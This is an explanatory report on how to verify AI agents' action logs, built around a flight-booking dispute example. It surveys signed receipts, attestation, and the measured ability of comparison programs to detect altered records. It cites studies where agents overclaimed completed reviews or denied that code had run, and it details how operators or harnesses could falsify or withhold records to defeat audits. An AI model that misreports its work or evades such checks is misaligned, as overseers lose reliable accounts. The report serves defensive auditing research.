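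The token is also a problem, because Figuera's model has one owner, one agent and the services that the agent calls, whereas here the order reaches C through a second company. B might order through its own airline account, with a token from its own operator. The key in that token would probably belong to B's operator, so C's receipt would be intact in the public log but the user couldn't read it. C could give the auditor a fresh statement, but by then C would know about the dispute.

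Encrypting each receipt for more than one reader could remedy this. Figuera sketches this approach for regulators, who could then read receipts during an audit without the owner's help. The same technique would let both B's operator and the user read C's receipt, provided the token carried both keys and C insisted on using them.

### What a receipt costs

Figuera measured the cryptography on an Apple M2 laptop, with a mock log running inside the test program.

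| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of a signed, encrypted receipt | 467 bytes |
| Median time to create one | 0.45 ms |
| Median time to verify one | 0.28 ms |
| Time to verify 100,000 in a batch | About 32 seconds |

A receipt is the same size for a one-line order and a large file because it contains only their hashes. An agent that made 10,000 calls in a day would produce less than 5 MB of receipts, which its owner could check in just over three seconds. A service that handles 1,000 calls per second would use almost half of one processor core to create receipts.

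The measurements don't include the time it takes to reach a real public log. Figuera suggests that services answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background, so the agent never waits. Until the receipt reaches the log, no outside party holds it, and C could still replace it.

### False and repeated receipts

Sello cannot detect a false receipt if the service and the agent's operator agree on it. Figuera replies that a real action usually involves several services, and that only a real action produces receipts from all of them. If B and C invented a ticket purchase, for example, the payment company's receipt would be missing. Figuera describes this as an additional defence, not a cryptographic guarantee. It helps least with facts that only one service observed. The payment company would know the price of the ticket, but only C would have seen the wording of the order.

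A service can also replay an event by encrypting and signing the same description again. The new receipt has different bytes and still verifies, so B might seem to have ordered two tickets. Sello tells owners to treat receipts as one event if they have the same service key, token, action type, input and output hashes, and time to the nearest second. The service writes the timestamp, so a dishonest one can defeat this rule by putting a later time in the copy. B's operator could protect itself by including a unique number in every order. Two genuine orders would then have different input hashes, and a repeated hash would point to a replay or a resent message.

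The receipts an owner finds may be an incomplete record of the agent's activity, because the agent can avoid services that issue receipts, and whoever runs a log can withhold some of the receipts in it.

### Whether services will take part

Figuera considers services' lack of incentive to issue receipts Sello's most fundamental limitation. When the paper appeared in May 2026, no service issued Sello receipts, no law required them, and no customers were asking for them. Figuera suggests this could change if regulators prescribed a receipt format, payment systems settled only with services that issue receipts, or customers paid more for services that do.

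Sello has since released Python and TypeScript packages, but neither package's page names a service that issues receipts. The Python page lists a June 2026 release that lets services create receipts, though owners still need separate tools to read them. The documentation for a slightly later version of the TypeScript package lists checking proofs from a live public log and managing service identities in production as future work.

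Such evidence is more developed for payments. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a merchant to answer every purchase attempt by an agent with a Checkout Receipt. The merchant first signs a description of the purchase. The user, or an agent acting within limits the user has signed, then signs a "mandate" containing the hash of that description. The merchant's receipt refers to the mandate by its hash.

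If B had bought the ticket this way without the user present, C's signed description would list the cabin as "business" and its hash would be signed with B's key. Neither operator could later change the order without contradicting its own signature. B's signature would also show that C did not invent the order, which a Sello receipt does not show. The merchant must also check the purchase against the user's signed limits, so C would have refused the order if those limits had excluded business class.

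AP2's Checkout Receipt goes to the shopping agent, not to a public log, but the merchant may also supply the mandate and receipt in a dispute. A separate signed Payment Receipt goes to the agent, the company that provides the payment credentials and, if one is involved, the payment network. B's operator therefore couldn't suppress the evidence by deleting its own copies. However, the specification doesn't set rules for keeping receipts or for passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, as A would have to do with B.

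Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, and released version 0.2 at the same time. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, drawing on AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard.

Other designs differ in what the service signs. In x402, a protocol for paying for web requests, a server can sign a receipt after a paid call. According to x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, the receipt contains the web address, the payer's wallet, the payment network, the time and, optionally, a transaction number. It has no hash of the request, so it would show that B paid C but not that r4 was edited. The server's signed offer includes the price, which might suggest that the fare was business class.

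Vouched's *Audit trails* describes a receipt that would expose the edit. A server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, signs a hash of the method, the parameters and the result, and attaches the signature to its response. But even Vouched, a vendor, expects in *A Receipt for Everything Your AI Agent Does* that most everyday AI tools won't issue receipts until a regulator or a major contract requires it.

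For now, receiver-signed receipts are more plausible for purchases, where sellers already expect disputes, than for searches or file edits. Brian Kuan, who wrote Halo-record, told Zorz that one AI standard now requires tamper-evident logging and that insurers have begun to ask about it. An operator could meet such a requirement with its own log, so the requirement gives the services an agent calls little reason to sign anything.

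### Remote attestation

If services issue no receipts, the auditor may have only the operator's own recorder to rely on. Remote attestation can show what software that recorder was running. The IETF's architecture for remote attestation is Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS).

It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, likens it to a sealed room. The processor encrypts that area's memory and shields it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. In principle, even the machine's operator cannot read or change what runs there.

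An attestation for B's recorder would take four steps:

1. The chip hashes the recorder's code and settings when it loads them. This hash is the measurement.
2. The chip signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. RATS calls the signed statement Evidence.
3. A verifier compares the measurement with the hashes of approved software and checks the manufacturer's endorsement of the chip.
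4. The verifier issues an Attestation Result, and the auditor decides whether to rely on it.

The Evidence must also cover either r4 itself or the public key that verifies the recorder's signatures. Otherwise B's operator could obtain a valid attestation for an honest recorder and use a different program to sign r4′.

If the approved recorder creates its signing key inside the protected area and never releases it, B's operator cannot edit r4 and sign it again, even though the operator owns the machine. Attestation also helps with the sealing schemes that replace their keys after each record, because an auditor can read the attested program's source code and confirm that it erases the old keys.

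Siddique promotes cMCP, an open-source gateway that applies the idea to agents' tool calls. It checks each call against a written policy inside the protected area and adds the decision to a sealed log. The attestation covers a hash of the policy, so an auditor could confirm that an economy-only rule was in force and see whether the gateway allowed the order. cMCP is a developer preview and attests only to the gateway, though attestation of the tool server is planned. It can also run on ordinary hardware, but its records then lack the chip's guarantee.

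### What a measurement leaves open

A measurement identifies software but does not show that the software works properly. If the approved recorder has a bug that drops the cabin class from orders, the attestation will still verify even though the records are wrong. Someone therefore has to examine the code and policy behind each approved hash.

The attested recorder can also record only what it receives. B's harness could send the business-class order straight to C and give the recorder an economy order. A gateway on the only route to C would prevent this, for instance if only the gateway held the credentials that C accepts. The gateway would still record only the messages and could not show that their contents are true. ArkForge's *MCP Execution Attestation* acknowledges the same limit for receipts made by a proxy. If a tool returns fabricated data, the receipt records that data unchanged.

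The hardware also has weaknesses. Siddique lists side channels, which leak secrets through indirect signals such as timing, and flaws in the firmware beneath the protected area. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't have physical possession of the machine. The TEE.fail attack used equipment costing less than $1,000 to break fully patched AMD and Intel systems and extract the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can falsely attest that approved software produced a record.

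That matters in the flight case because the suspect may own the hardware. If B's recorder runs in its operator's server room, the operator has the physical access that the guarantee excludes. A machine rented from a cloud provider reduces this risk, but the auditor then has to trust the provider's staff as well as the chip's manufacturer. For deployments that can't rely on a single verifier, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend checking the Evidence again against independent lists of approved software. This protects against a dishonest verifier, but not against Evidence signed with a stolen chip key.

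### What software wrote a record, and when it existed

Kühlewind and Birkholz distinguish attestation, which addresses whether a record is authentic, from transparency logging, which addresses whether it existed as claimed. For r4, the auditor wants to know both what software wrote the record and whether this version existed at 14:00, because answering one question does not rule out a lie about the other.

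| Evidence for r4′, which says "economy" | What B's operator could have done |
|---|---|
| Attestation only | Discarded the true record at 18:00, set the clock back, and given the approved recorder an invented order |
| Log entry from 14:00 only | Had an unapproved program write "economy" when B placed the order |
| Both | Given the approved recorder a false order at 14:00 |

Kühlewind and Birkholz allow a record to carry both kinds of evidence, so that the log's receipt also covers the attestation. If no attestation is available, the record can note its absence, which they consider relevant to an audit. With both kinds of evidence, B's operator would have had to prepare the lie before anybody complained. It would also have had to send C a different order from the one it showed the recorder, and a receipt from C would contain the hash of the order C received.

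## Testing whether a false record can be detected

Few services issue receipts and few operators run attested recorders, so an auditor will usually have only the log that the harness wrote. In the most direct measurement of this problem so far, Dai and colleagues tested how well such an auditor can detect a false log. They also tested a remedy called the second account, a log of the same run written by a process outside the harness.

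### The runs and the alterations

Dai and colleagues tested five coding-agent harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen bug-fixing tasks, each with a seven-minute limit. Eight tasks recreate failures from production software with synthetic data. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice per model. There were 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which was used with only three of the harnesses.

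Each false record was a copy of a genuine one, changed in one place. An omission removes a message, a tool call or a tool's output. A rewrite changes one, such as by turning a failed test into a passed one, and a fabrication adds one that never happened. Early versions of the altering program left technical traces, and a model that saw the original and the copy side by side picked out the altered one 84% of the time. After five rounds of repairs to the program, this fell to 57.5%, which is not significantly better than guessing. A model from another company still reached 61%, so a few traces probably remained.

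The team wrote down its predictions before each experiment, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Of 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held exactly as written, and the paper lists the ones that failed.

### Frameworks and seals

None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote the log itself and, in one case, also computed its checksum. The other thirteen kept no such log. A language model judged each framework's source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A second audit, using a model from another company, also found no framework that passed. All sixteen publish their source, so the result doesn't cover closed products such as Claude Code.

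To test whether a seal would have helped, the researchers added a hash chain to aider and made it write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never wrote, claiming that every test passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because a seal covers whatever the harness writes, including false entries.

### What readers noticed

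Three models then read the records from the Claude-driven runs. They had to name the bug the agent had worked on, which is a question about the software, not about blame. In separate sessions, they judged whether somebody had altered a record. Groups of human volunteers did the same on samples or the full set of altered records.

The models also had to quote evidence for their answers and label each quotation as corroborated or as the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then checked who had written each quoted passage. The rule leniently counted a tool's output as corroboration even though the harness had filed it.

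| Reader | Named the bug | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence the rule found corroborated | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

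The records were clearly useful, since models that saw only the final code named the bug in at most 17% of runs. The rates in the table may be somewhat high because other models graded the answers. When people re-marked 25 answers based on full records, they accepted 12 as correct, while the grading models had accepted 18.

All three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Only 16% to 22% of their quotations came from material written outside the harness, namely the failing test's output before the run and the code changes at the end, which the researchers had supplied. The models could therefore establish what the bug was, but they relied on the harness for everything between those two points.

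Gemini flagged the most altered copies but also 42% of the clean originals. Its flag rate was 43.5 percentage points higher for altered copies than for originals, the same gap as Claude's, so Gemini flagged more of both without being better at telling them apart. Larger changes were no easier to find, as Claude flagged between 44% and 53% of altered copies whatever the size of the altered entry.

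Readers did no better with the logs from which aider had omitted a reply. Dai and colleagues asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether each log was a faithful account. Claude called 7 of the 14 incomplete logs unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 faithful ones. The invented sentence about passing tests was easier to spot, because the log showed no output from any such tests. Claude flagged it every time and DeepSeek 11 times out of 14. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

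*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that no method can tell from a log alone whether something was omitted, if the omission left no trace. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and an unapproved third, and its log leaves out the third. The log is then identical to that of an agent that sent only the two approved emails. A method that reads only this log must give the same verdict on both agents, so it will be wrong about one of them unless it declines to decide. Signatures don't help, because they verify in both cases. A careless omission might leave a trace that a good reader could notice, such as an answer to a question that no longer appears.

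### Calls missing from SWE-agent's logs

One harness, SWE-agent, produced misleading records without any interference. Run as released, it lost tool calls from its log in 19 of the 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The logs were missing 37 of the 412 calls the model made (9%).

SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same when a call contained an argument it didn't accept. The rejected calls never ran, but the log omits what the agent tried to do, and nothing in it indicates a gap. Across 365 unaltered records from the three sets of runs, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. They discovered the missing calls only because they had a second account of the same runs.

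### Comparing two accounts in both directions

Every harness has to call its model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues recorded the second account at these two points. A proxy between the harness and the model copies every request and reply. A separate monitor logs every process that starts and every file that changes. The entries go into an append-only, hash-chained table, and a public service timestamps the latest hash.

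A program then compares the two accounts entry by entry. If L is the set of entries in the second account and R the set in the harness's record, it computes two differences:

- L \ R, the entries that the second account has and the record lacks, which are omissions;
- R \ L, the entries that the record has and the second account lacks, which are fabrications or rewrites.

Suppose B's agent had run with such a second account. At 14:00 the proxy would have copied the model's order for a business-class ticket. If r4 says "economy", the business-class order appears in L \ R and the economy order in R \ L. The result is the same whether somebody edited r4 at 18:00 or B's harness originally wrote "economy". A seal or an anchor could have exposed only the 18:00 edit.

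Zhao connects this comparison with two properties that financial auditors test separately. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that the record includes every event. R \ L tests occurrence and L \ R tests completeness, but only for events that the second account captured.

Some differences have innocent causes. Harnesses add text, such as error messages, and the last tool output of a run often does not go back to the model, so the proxy cannot record it. The comparison therefore needs a list of exemptions. Dai and colleagues defined these by the structure of the record, never by the wording of an entry, which a forger could imitate.

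The basic mechanism took about 230 lines of code, plus a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each log format. The proxy added about one millisecond to a typical model call. The second account has to hold 1.08 times as much data as the record it checks. The prototype stored 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the prototype kept each version.

### Detection rates and false alarms

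| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider made to write falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude-driven runs, with the original at hand | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Held-out records from DeepSeek-driven runs, five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 or 1 of 115, depending on the exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three formats, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
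| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two formats, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

An auditor has only the disputed record, not a clean original to compare it with, so the last three tests are the most realistic. On the held-out records, the program found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications.

The false-alarm rate in that test is hard to interpret. The program flagged 37 of 115 clean records with only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, and one with the full list. Most of the 37 alarms came from final tool outputs that the model never received. The team had already exempted these outputs for one log format and extended the exemption to two more after seeing the records. The extension is reasonable because those outputs are harmless for the same reason in every format. But a rule adjusted to a set of records will produce few false alarms on that set,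 so one is probably too low an estimate for new records. An estimate based on the 37 alarms is too high for an auditor who already knows about the final outputs.

For the GPT-5.5 runs, the team therefore fixed all rules and exemptions before the records existed. The program found all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions, and it flagged none of the 84 clean records as containing a fabrication or rewrite. The missed rewrite was in a final tool output. Nineteen of the clean records were already missing a SWE-agent call. The program correctly reported omissions in 15 of these but overlooked the other four, a lower detection rate than for the planted omissions.

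The program raised no false alarms in 84 clean records, but a program that hardly ever raises an alarm would produce the same result. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean records with the second account of a different run, and the program flagged all of them. The result from the 84 records is still statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, which would matter to an auditor with thousands of reports.

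Cline and opencode ran later under the same rules. Their 52 detections out of 56 include all eight omissions in opencode's records. The scoring program chosen in advance found only three of these omissions because it could not properly read opencode's exported database. The team counted the other five after decoding the export.

They also tested the comparison against an adversarial model that had access to the rules, the exemptions and the second account. Its task was to add fabrications that the program would miss, and it found one gap. A small repair closed the gap, and the repaired program caught all 50 attempts in a second round, even though the adversary had been told about the repair. However, the repaired program also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from cline, where the original had flagged none.

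### A harness that deceives the model

A dishonest harness could send the model the same false information that it writes in its record. The proxy would then copy that information, and the two accounts would agree. Dai and colleagues modified mini-swe-agent so that when the task's test failed, it reported a pass to the model and wrote a pass in the record.

The monitor on the other side exposed this. When a process ends, it returns an exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and the monitor had logged the real code for the failed test. Comparing the exit codes revealed the false result in all 11 runs in which a test had failed, and flagged none of the 14 honest runs. A reader who had the second account but didn't compare the exit codes could still be misled. In two runs, the bug remained at the end. Claude correctly said so when it had only the harness's record, but changed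 its answer after also receiving the second account, which repeated the false test result.

Exit codes don't expose every false record. If B's harness hid the economy seats that B1 had found, the fare search would still have ended successfully with a normal exit code. To detect the omission, the auditor would need a copy of the search results from the fare service.

### False reports by the agent itself

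The comparison cannot detect that a statement is false if the model really made it. If the model writes that it ran a test when it did not, and the harness records this statement correctly, the statement appears in both accounts. Dai and colleagues therefore distinguish evidence that somebody said something from evidence that it was true.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents in its tests left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Most of these incomplete runs, between 59% and 96% depending on the model, ended with a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

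Independent logs of an agent's actions can expose false reports. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents encountered planted code that posed a security problem. Thirteen of their final reports mentioned the problem, and three of these denied that the code had run. Logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a simpler check, in which the software running the agent signs a receipt for every tool call. If the model reports that a search returned five results and the receipt records three, the mismatch is visible. This check can catch a model misreporting its work, but not falsification by the software that signs the receipts.

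### When the operator is the suspect

Dai and colleagues treat the harness as the adversary and assume the operator is honest. In the GPT-5.5 runs, they enforced part of this separation by letting the harness reach the outside world only through the proxy and giving it no permission to write the monitor's entries. But whoever owns the database can still remove its protections and rewrite the second account. In the flight case, that would be B's operator, who could change both accounts to "economy".

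A copy held by the model provider would help here. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the second account byte for byte, and the comparison gave the same findings with either. If B's model came from an outside provider, the provider's copy of the reply would still contain "business" even after B's operator rewrote everything else.

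This evidence is not always available. For cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls. The team also retrieved the 708 copies within 24 hours, but a dispute may begin months later. An operator that runs a model on its own machines has no outside provider, so, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, the second account is only a consistency check under the operator's control. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a dedicated recorder for agents, has a similar limit because its ledger does not yet support outside anchors.

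### From coding tasks to delegated work

The tests involved short coding tasks, single agents and one operator. Coding agents mostly act by starting processes and changing files, which the monitor can log. B's most important action is a message to another company, so its second account would also have to record outgoing calls to services. Otherwise, if B's model ordered an economy seat but the harness sent C an order for business class, neither the proxy nor the monitor would necessarily record the difference.

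When one agent delegates to another, the request may reach the second agent's model as a user prompt, and the program does not check the user prompts in a record for fabrications. If B's harness falsified the request it had received from A, the comparison could therefore miss the change. A's signed copy of r1 would be better evidence.

An entry that appears in only one record also needs interpretation, because the mismatch alone does not show its cause. Zhao describes a hypothetical email gateway that shows four messages from an agent's account, while the agent's log has three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person who shared the account may have sent the message.

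No one seems to have independently replicated the study yet. Zhao cites its hash-chain result to support a similar argument, but uses constructed examples and runs no agents.

### Whether a record contains enough

A true and unaltered record can still lack the information an auditor needs. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often simple rules miss such gaps. It mainly measures whether evidence is sufficient to answer questions about a decision, such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy, although Dai and colleagues describe it as a test for tampering.

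The benchmark has 64 synthetic cases, made by pairing each of eight kinds of evidence with each of eight conditions. One condition leaves the evidence complete, and the other seven remove or confuse part of it, for example by deleting the delegation or giving conflicting identities. Only the eight complete cases contain enough evidence.

| Rule for accepting the evidence | Cases accepted | Accepted wrongly, as a share of all cases |
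|---|---|---|
| Any trace of the decision exists | 56 | 75% |
| A record in a valid format exists | 56 | 75% |
| A ledger entry, such as a signed or hash-chained record, exists | 40 | 50% |
| Four standard kinds of document all exist | 8 | 0% |
| A validator for that kind of evidence passes | 8 | 0% |

If r1 were missing from the flight report, the auditor could not tell what A had authorised, even if r4 were signed, anchored and genuine. The report would still pass the ledger rule.

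Solozobov also tested a program that examines each required property separately. It accepted none of the insufficient cases, but classified only 56% of the individual properties correctly. It did worst on what the agent was allowed to do and what it actually did, with 25% correct. Fixed rules generated both the cases and the correct answers, so these percentages describe the benchmark, not real logs. The simple rules are also deliberately weak.

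A false record can still be sufficient. The edited r4, signed again by B's operator, could fill every field that the benchmark requires. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) also specifies the method behind the benchmark only for agents that act for a single principal, whereas A, B and C in the flight case each answer to a different one.

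## Knowing whether records are missing

B's operator can withhold r4, which is simpler than editing it. The auditor then receives seven unaltered records, r0 to r3 and r5 to r7, each with a valid signature and an inclusion proof. They show that B1 found economy seats and that C issued a business-class ticket, so a reader will probably blame the airline.

| Question | What answers it | Answer for the report without r4 |
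|---|---|---|
| Is this record genuine? | A signature | Yes, for all seven |
| Is it in the log? | An inclusion proof | Yes, for all seven |
| Are these all the records? | A trustworthy count of the records that should be there | No, but the signatures and proofs don't reveal it |

If r5 names r4 as its parent, the auditor will notice that r4 is missing. But C may never have received an identifier for r4. Parent references also reveal only missing ancestors, as does the signed depth field in a delegation path.

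Nian and colleagues measure the completeness of a log separately from its level of detail. Their "action coverage rate" measures whether the relevant actions appear in the log, and their "record fidelity" measures whether each entry has enough fields to reconstruct what happened. A log that records every database call but omits the queries has good coverage but poor fidelity. However, an auditor has to know how many actions there were to calculate coverage.

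### Numbering the records of an excerpt

An attribution report is usually an excerpt from larger logs. If the booking agency handed over its whole log except r4, the hash chain would break at that point. But the agency can't disclose other customers' records, so its excerpt will have gaps in the chain whether or not it includes r4.

B's harness has to number each booking's records separately and sign each number with its record, so that an auditor can detect gaps. If it numbered the whole log in one sequence, r3 might be number 5,012 and r6 number 5,090, and the auditor couldn't tell whether any of the 77 records in between concerned this booking. With separate numbering, r2, r3, r4 and r6 are numbers 1 to 4, and leaving out r4 produces the sequence 1, 2, 4. Leaving out r6 produces 1, 2, 3, which has no gap, so the auditor also needs a signed total of the booking's records.

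Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft applies this idea to sessions. The closing record should include the number of records in the session. If a crash prevents the agent from writing a record, the agent must add an error record about the gap when it resumes. If the agent splits its work into parallel paths, each path gets its own session, and the original session must contain a delegation record that identifies the new one.

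These rules don't reveal a missing session if no other record mentions it, because its opening record, closing record and count disappear with it. Shaw notes in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) that the draft had reached revision 11 by November 2026 and that this revision adds signed completeness statements. Such a statement can be false, but the signer can't easily deny having signed it if a missing record turns up elsewhere.

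### Hartung's verifiable excerpts

Hartung (2019), in *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, developed a scheme called SALVE for checking excerpts for omissions. In one of Hartung's examples, a bank has to show a court every transaction on one customer's account without exposing the accounts of others. The scheme works as follows:

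1. The writer assigns each record to one or more categories, such as a booking. Every record also belongs to the category "All".
2. The writer keeps a counter for each category, and signs each record together with the new values of its counters.
3. At the end of each period, the writer adds a signed marker with the totals for every category that changed. It then replaces its signing key and erases the old one.
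4. An excerpt contains all records in the requested category and every marker in the log. The writer signs the whole excerpt with its current key.

Suppose B's log also contains d1, a record about customer D's booking, and that the first period ends after r6.

| Record | Counters signed with it |
|---|---|
| r2 | All 1, trip-17 1 |
| r3 | All 2, trip-17 2 |
| d1 | All 3, trip-D 1 |
| r4 | All 4, trip-17 3 |
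| r6 | All 5, trip-17 4 |
| Marker | All 6, markers 1; totals so far: All 5, trip-17 4, trip-D 1 |

The correct excerpt for trip-17 consists of r2, r3, r4, r6 and the marker. An intruder who breaks in during the second period could try to shorten it in several ways:

- Without r4, the counters for trip-17 run 1, 2, 4.
- Without r4 and r6, they run 1, 2, but the marker gives a total of 4.
- Without r4, r6 and the marker, the excerpt seems to come from the first period. The signature over the whole excerpt would then have to come from the first period's key, which the machine has erased.

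Hartung proves that anyone who could pass off such an excerpt as complete could also forge signatures in the underlying signature scheme. The proof doesn't cover records from the period in which the intruder obtains the key. Shorter periods reduce this exposure but make excerpts longer. With daily periods, an excerpt from a year-old log includes 365 markers, so the auditor has to check about 370 signatures for a booking with four records. The markers also reveal how many records B's operator wrote in each category, which is information about other customers.

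An excerpt stays valid indefinitely, so one that B's operator produced before B ordered the ticket would still verify even though it lacks r4. The auditor therefore has to check that the excerpt covers the whole period in dispute.

Like other seals, SALVE can't stop an operator from signing a new log without r4 if the operator secretly kept the first key. B's operator could also have filed r4 under trip-D from the start, and then the counters for trip-17 would run 1, 2, 3 without a gap. Depositing each marker with an outside service would prevent the operator from rewriting the log later, because the deposited marker would show a total of 4, but it wouldn't expose an order filed under the wrong booking.

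### Ten receipts out of twenty

Receipts from the called services have a similar problem. In Sello, the user searches a transparency log by the hash of the agent's token. Figuera describes a log that holds twenty matching receipts but returns only ten. Those ten pass every check, and the user can't tell that others exist. Figuera calls this the retrieval gap. C's receipt for the business-class order could be among the missing ten.

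Receipts may be missing from search results because the log's operator withheld them, the search index is incomplete, or the user searched the wrong log. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, doesn't index arbitrary header fields, so searching it by token may require extra software.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed exhaustive answers | The log signs a statement that these are all the matching entries up to a certain log size | The log needs new query functions, and the user has to trust its answer unless contrary evidence appears |
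| Scanning the whole log | The user downloads every entry and searches for the token's hash | The download grows with everyone's activity |
| Several logs | Services submit each receipt to several independent logs, and the user queries all of them | Every extra log adds submissions, storage and queries |

A signed answer from the log is useful mainly if somebody else holds a receipt that the answer omits. If C kept its receipt and the inclusion proof, the user could use them to show that the answer was false.

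A user who scans the log doesn't have to trust the operator to search it honestly, because the user can recompute the root from the downloaded entries and compare it with the one the log witnesses signed. But a service that handles 1,000 calls per second would add about 40 GB to the log each day, at 467 bytes per Sello receipt.

With several logs, a single dishonest operator can't suppress a receipt. But in Sello's current format, the signed header names the log, so C would have to sign a separate copy of the receipt for each log.

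Sello's first version doesn't offer signed exhaustive answers. Its software for searching Rekor comes with a notice that it can find receipts but can't prove that it has found them all.

### Recording before acting

A record can also be missing because nobody wrote it. If B's harness sends the order and crashes before logging it, r4 never exists. The remedy is to store the record before letting the action run.

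Revision 01 of Sharif's draft requires AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk to write a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, moves money or delegates to another agent, and then a second record of the outcome. For other systems, the draft requires a record beforehand only when the agent's request is denied or passed to a human. A flight-booking agent would probably not count as high-risk, so B's operator could log the order afterwards and still follow the draft.

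The recorder fills in the `record_phase` field, which indicates when it wrote the entry. A false value would violate the draft's rules, but the hash chain would still verify. An outside timestamp on r4 from before C received the order would be better evidence. Sharif estimates that obtaining one takes 50 to 200 milliseconds.

Shaw tested whether a system that records first still keeps complete records when parts of it fail. The system's policy decision point, a service that decides whether each tool call may run, saves every decision in a database before answering and returns an error if it can't. Shaw used 13 kinds of fault to crash, freeze, slow or disconnect the system's components and fill its storage. Over 70 runs, including some without a fault, clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions. A checker outside the system compared the decisions received with the log and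 found none missing from it.

To confirm that the checker could detect a loss, Shaw changed one setting so that the database reported a record as saved before writing it to disk. Crashes then erased seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs, but the hash chain still passed verification every time.

The faults also left records of decisions that clients did not receive in time. In 287 cases no answer arrived, and another 4,548 answers came after the two-second deadline, when the client software normally stops waiting. A record written beforehand therefore shows that B had permission to order the ticket, but not that B sent the order. The auditor needs the outcome record or C's receipt to confirm that the order was sent.

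Recording first also limits speed. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log could handle about 58 decisions per second before delays became long. That is enough for roughly 500 agents making 10,000 decisions a day each, if they spread their work evenly. When the system can't record a decision, it can refuse the call, but by default it lets the call run and writes a separate note that no decision exists.

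### Actions that bypass the gateway

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) makes a stronger claim for a similar design. A gateway checks each proposed action against six conditions, including the authority the agent received and what it has already done in the session. Under the fifth condition, the gateway denies the action if it can't reach the evidence store. Muruaga concludes that the audit trail is complete because "no executed action lacks evidence".

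Suppose B's harness has its own login for the airline's ordering interface and sends the order straight to C. The gateway never receives the order, so it can't block or record it. Its evidence store still holds an unbroken chain of everything the gateway admitted. So the claim is true of admitted actions, but it is true of all executed actions only if every action has to pass through the gateway. Muruaga uses the narrower wording in the list of security goals, promising evidence for every admitted action.

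In Muruaga's test, the gateway blocked an attempt to act while the evidence store was down. That test can't cover an order that avoids the gateway. Muruaga's condition also checks only that the store is reachable, which doesn't guarantee that the store has saved the record. In Shaw's control experiment, the database was reachable and had confirmed the seven decisions it later lost.

The design also assumes that an attacker can't compromise the gateway or the evidence store. In the flight case, B's operator would probably run both. Muruaga recommends anchoring the latest hash so that truncation can be detected. Shaw likewise assumes that the operator is honest and that every call goes through the decision point.

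B's operator can close the other routes, for instance by giving C's login only to the gateway, but A's auditor would then have to verify those settings. C could offer stronger assurance by rejecting any order that arrives without proof that an outside log already contains a record of it. B's operator couldn't turn that rule off, but it would cover only orders sent to C.

### Estimating how many actions are missing

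If several incomplete logs cover the same actions, their overlap can be used to estimate how many actions they all missed. This method, capture-recapture, comes from counting hidden populations. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log contains 60% of the actions in the first. If it contains the same share of all actions, there were 60 / 0.6 = 100 actions. The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

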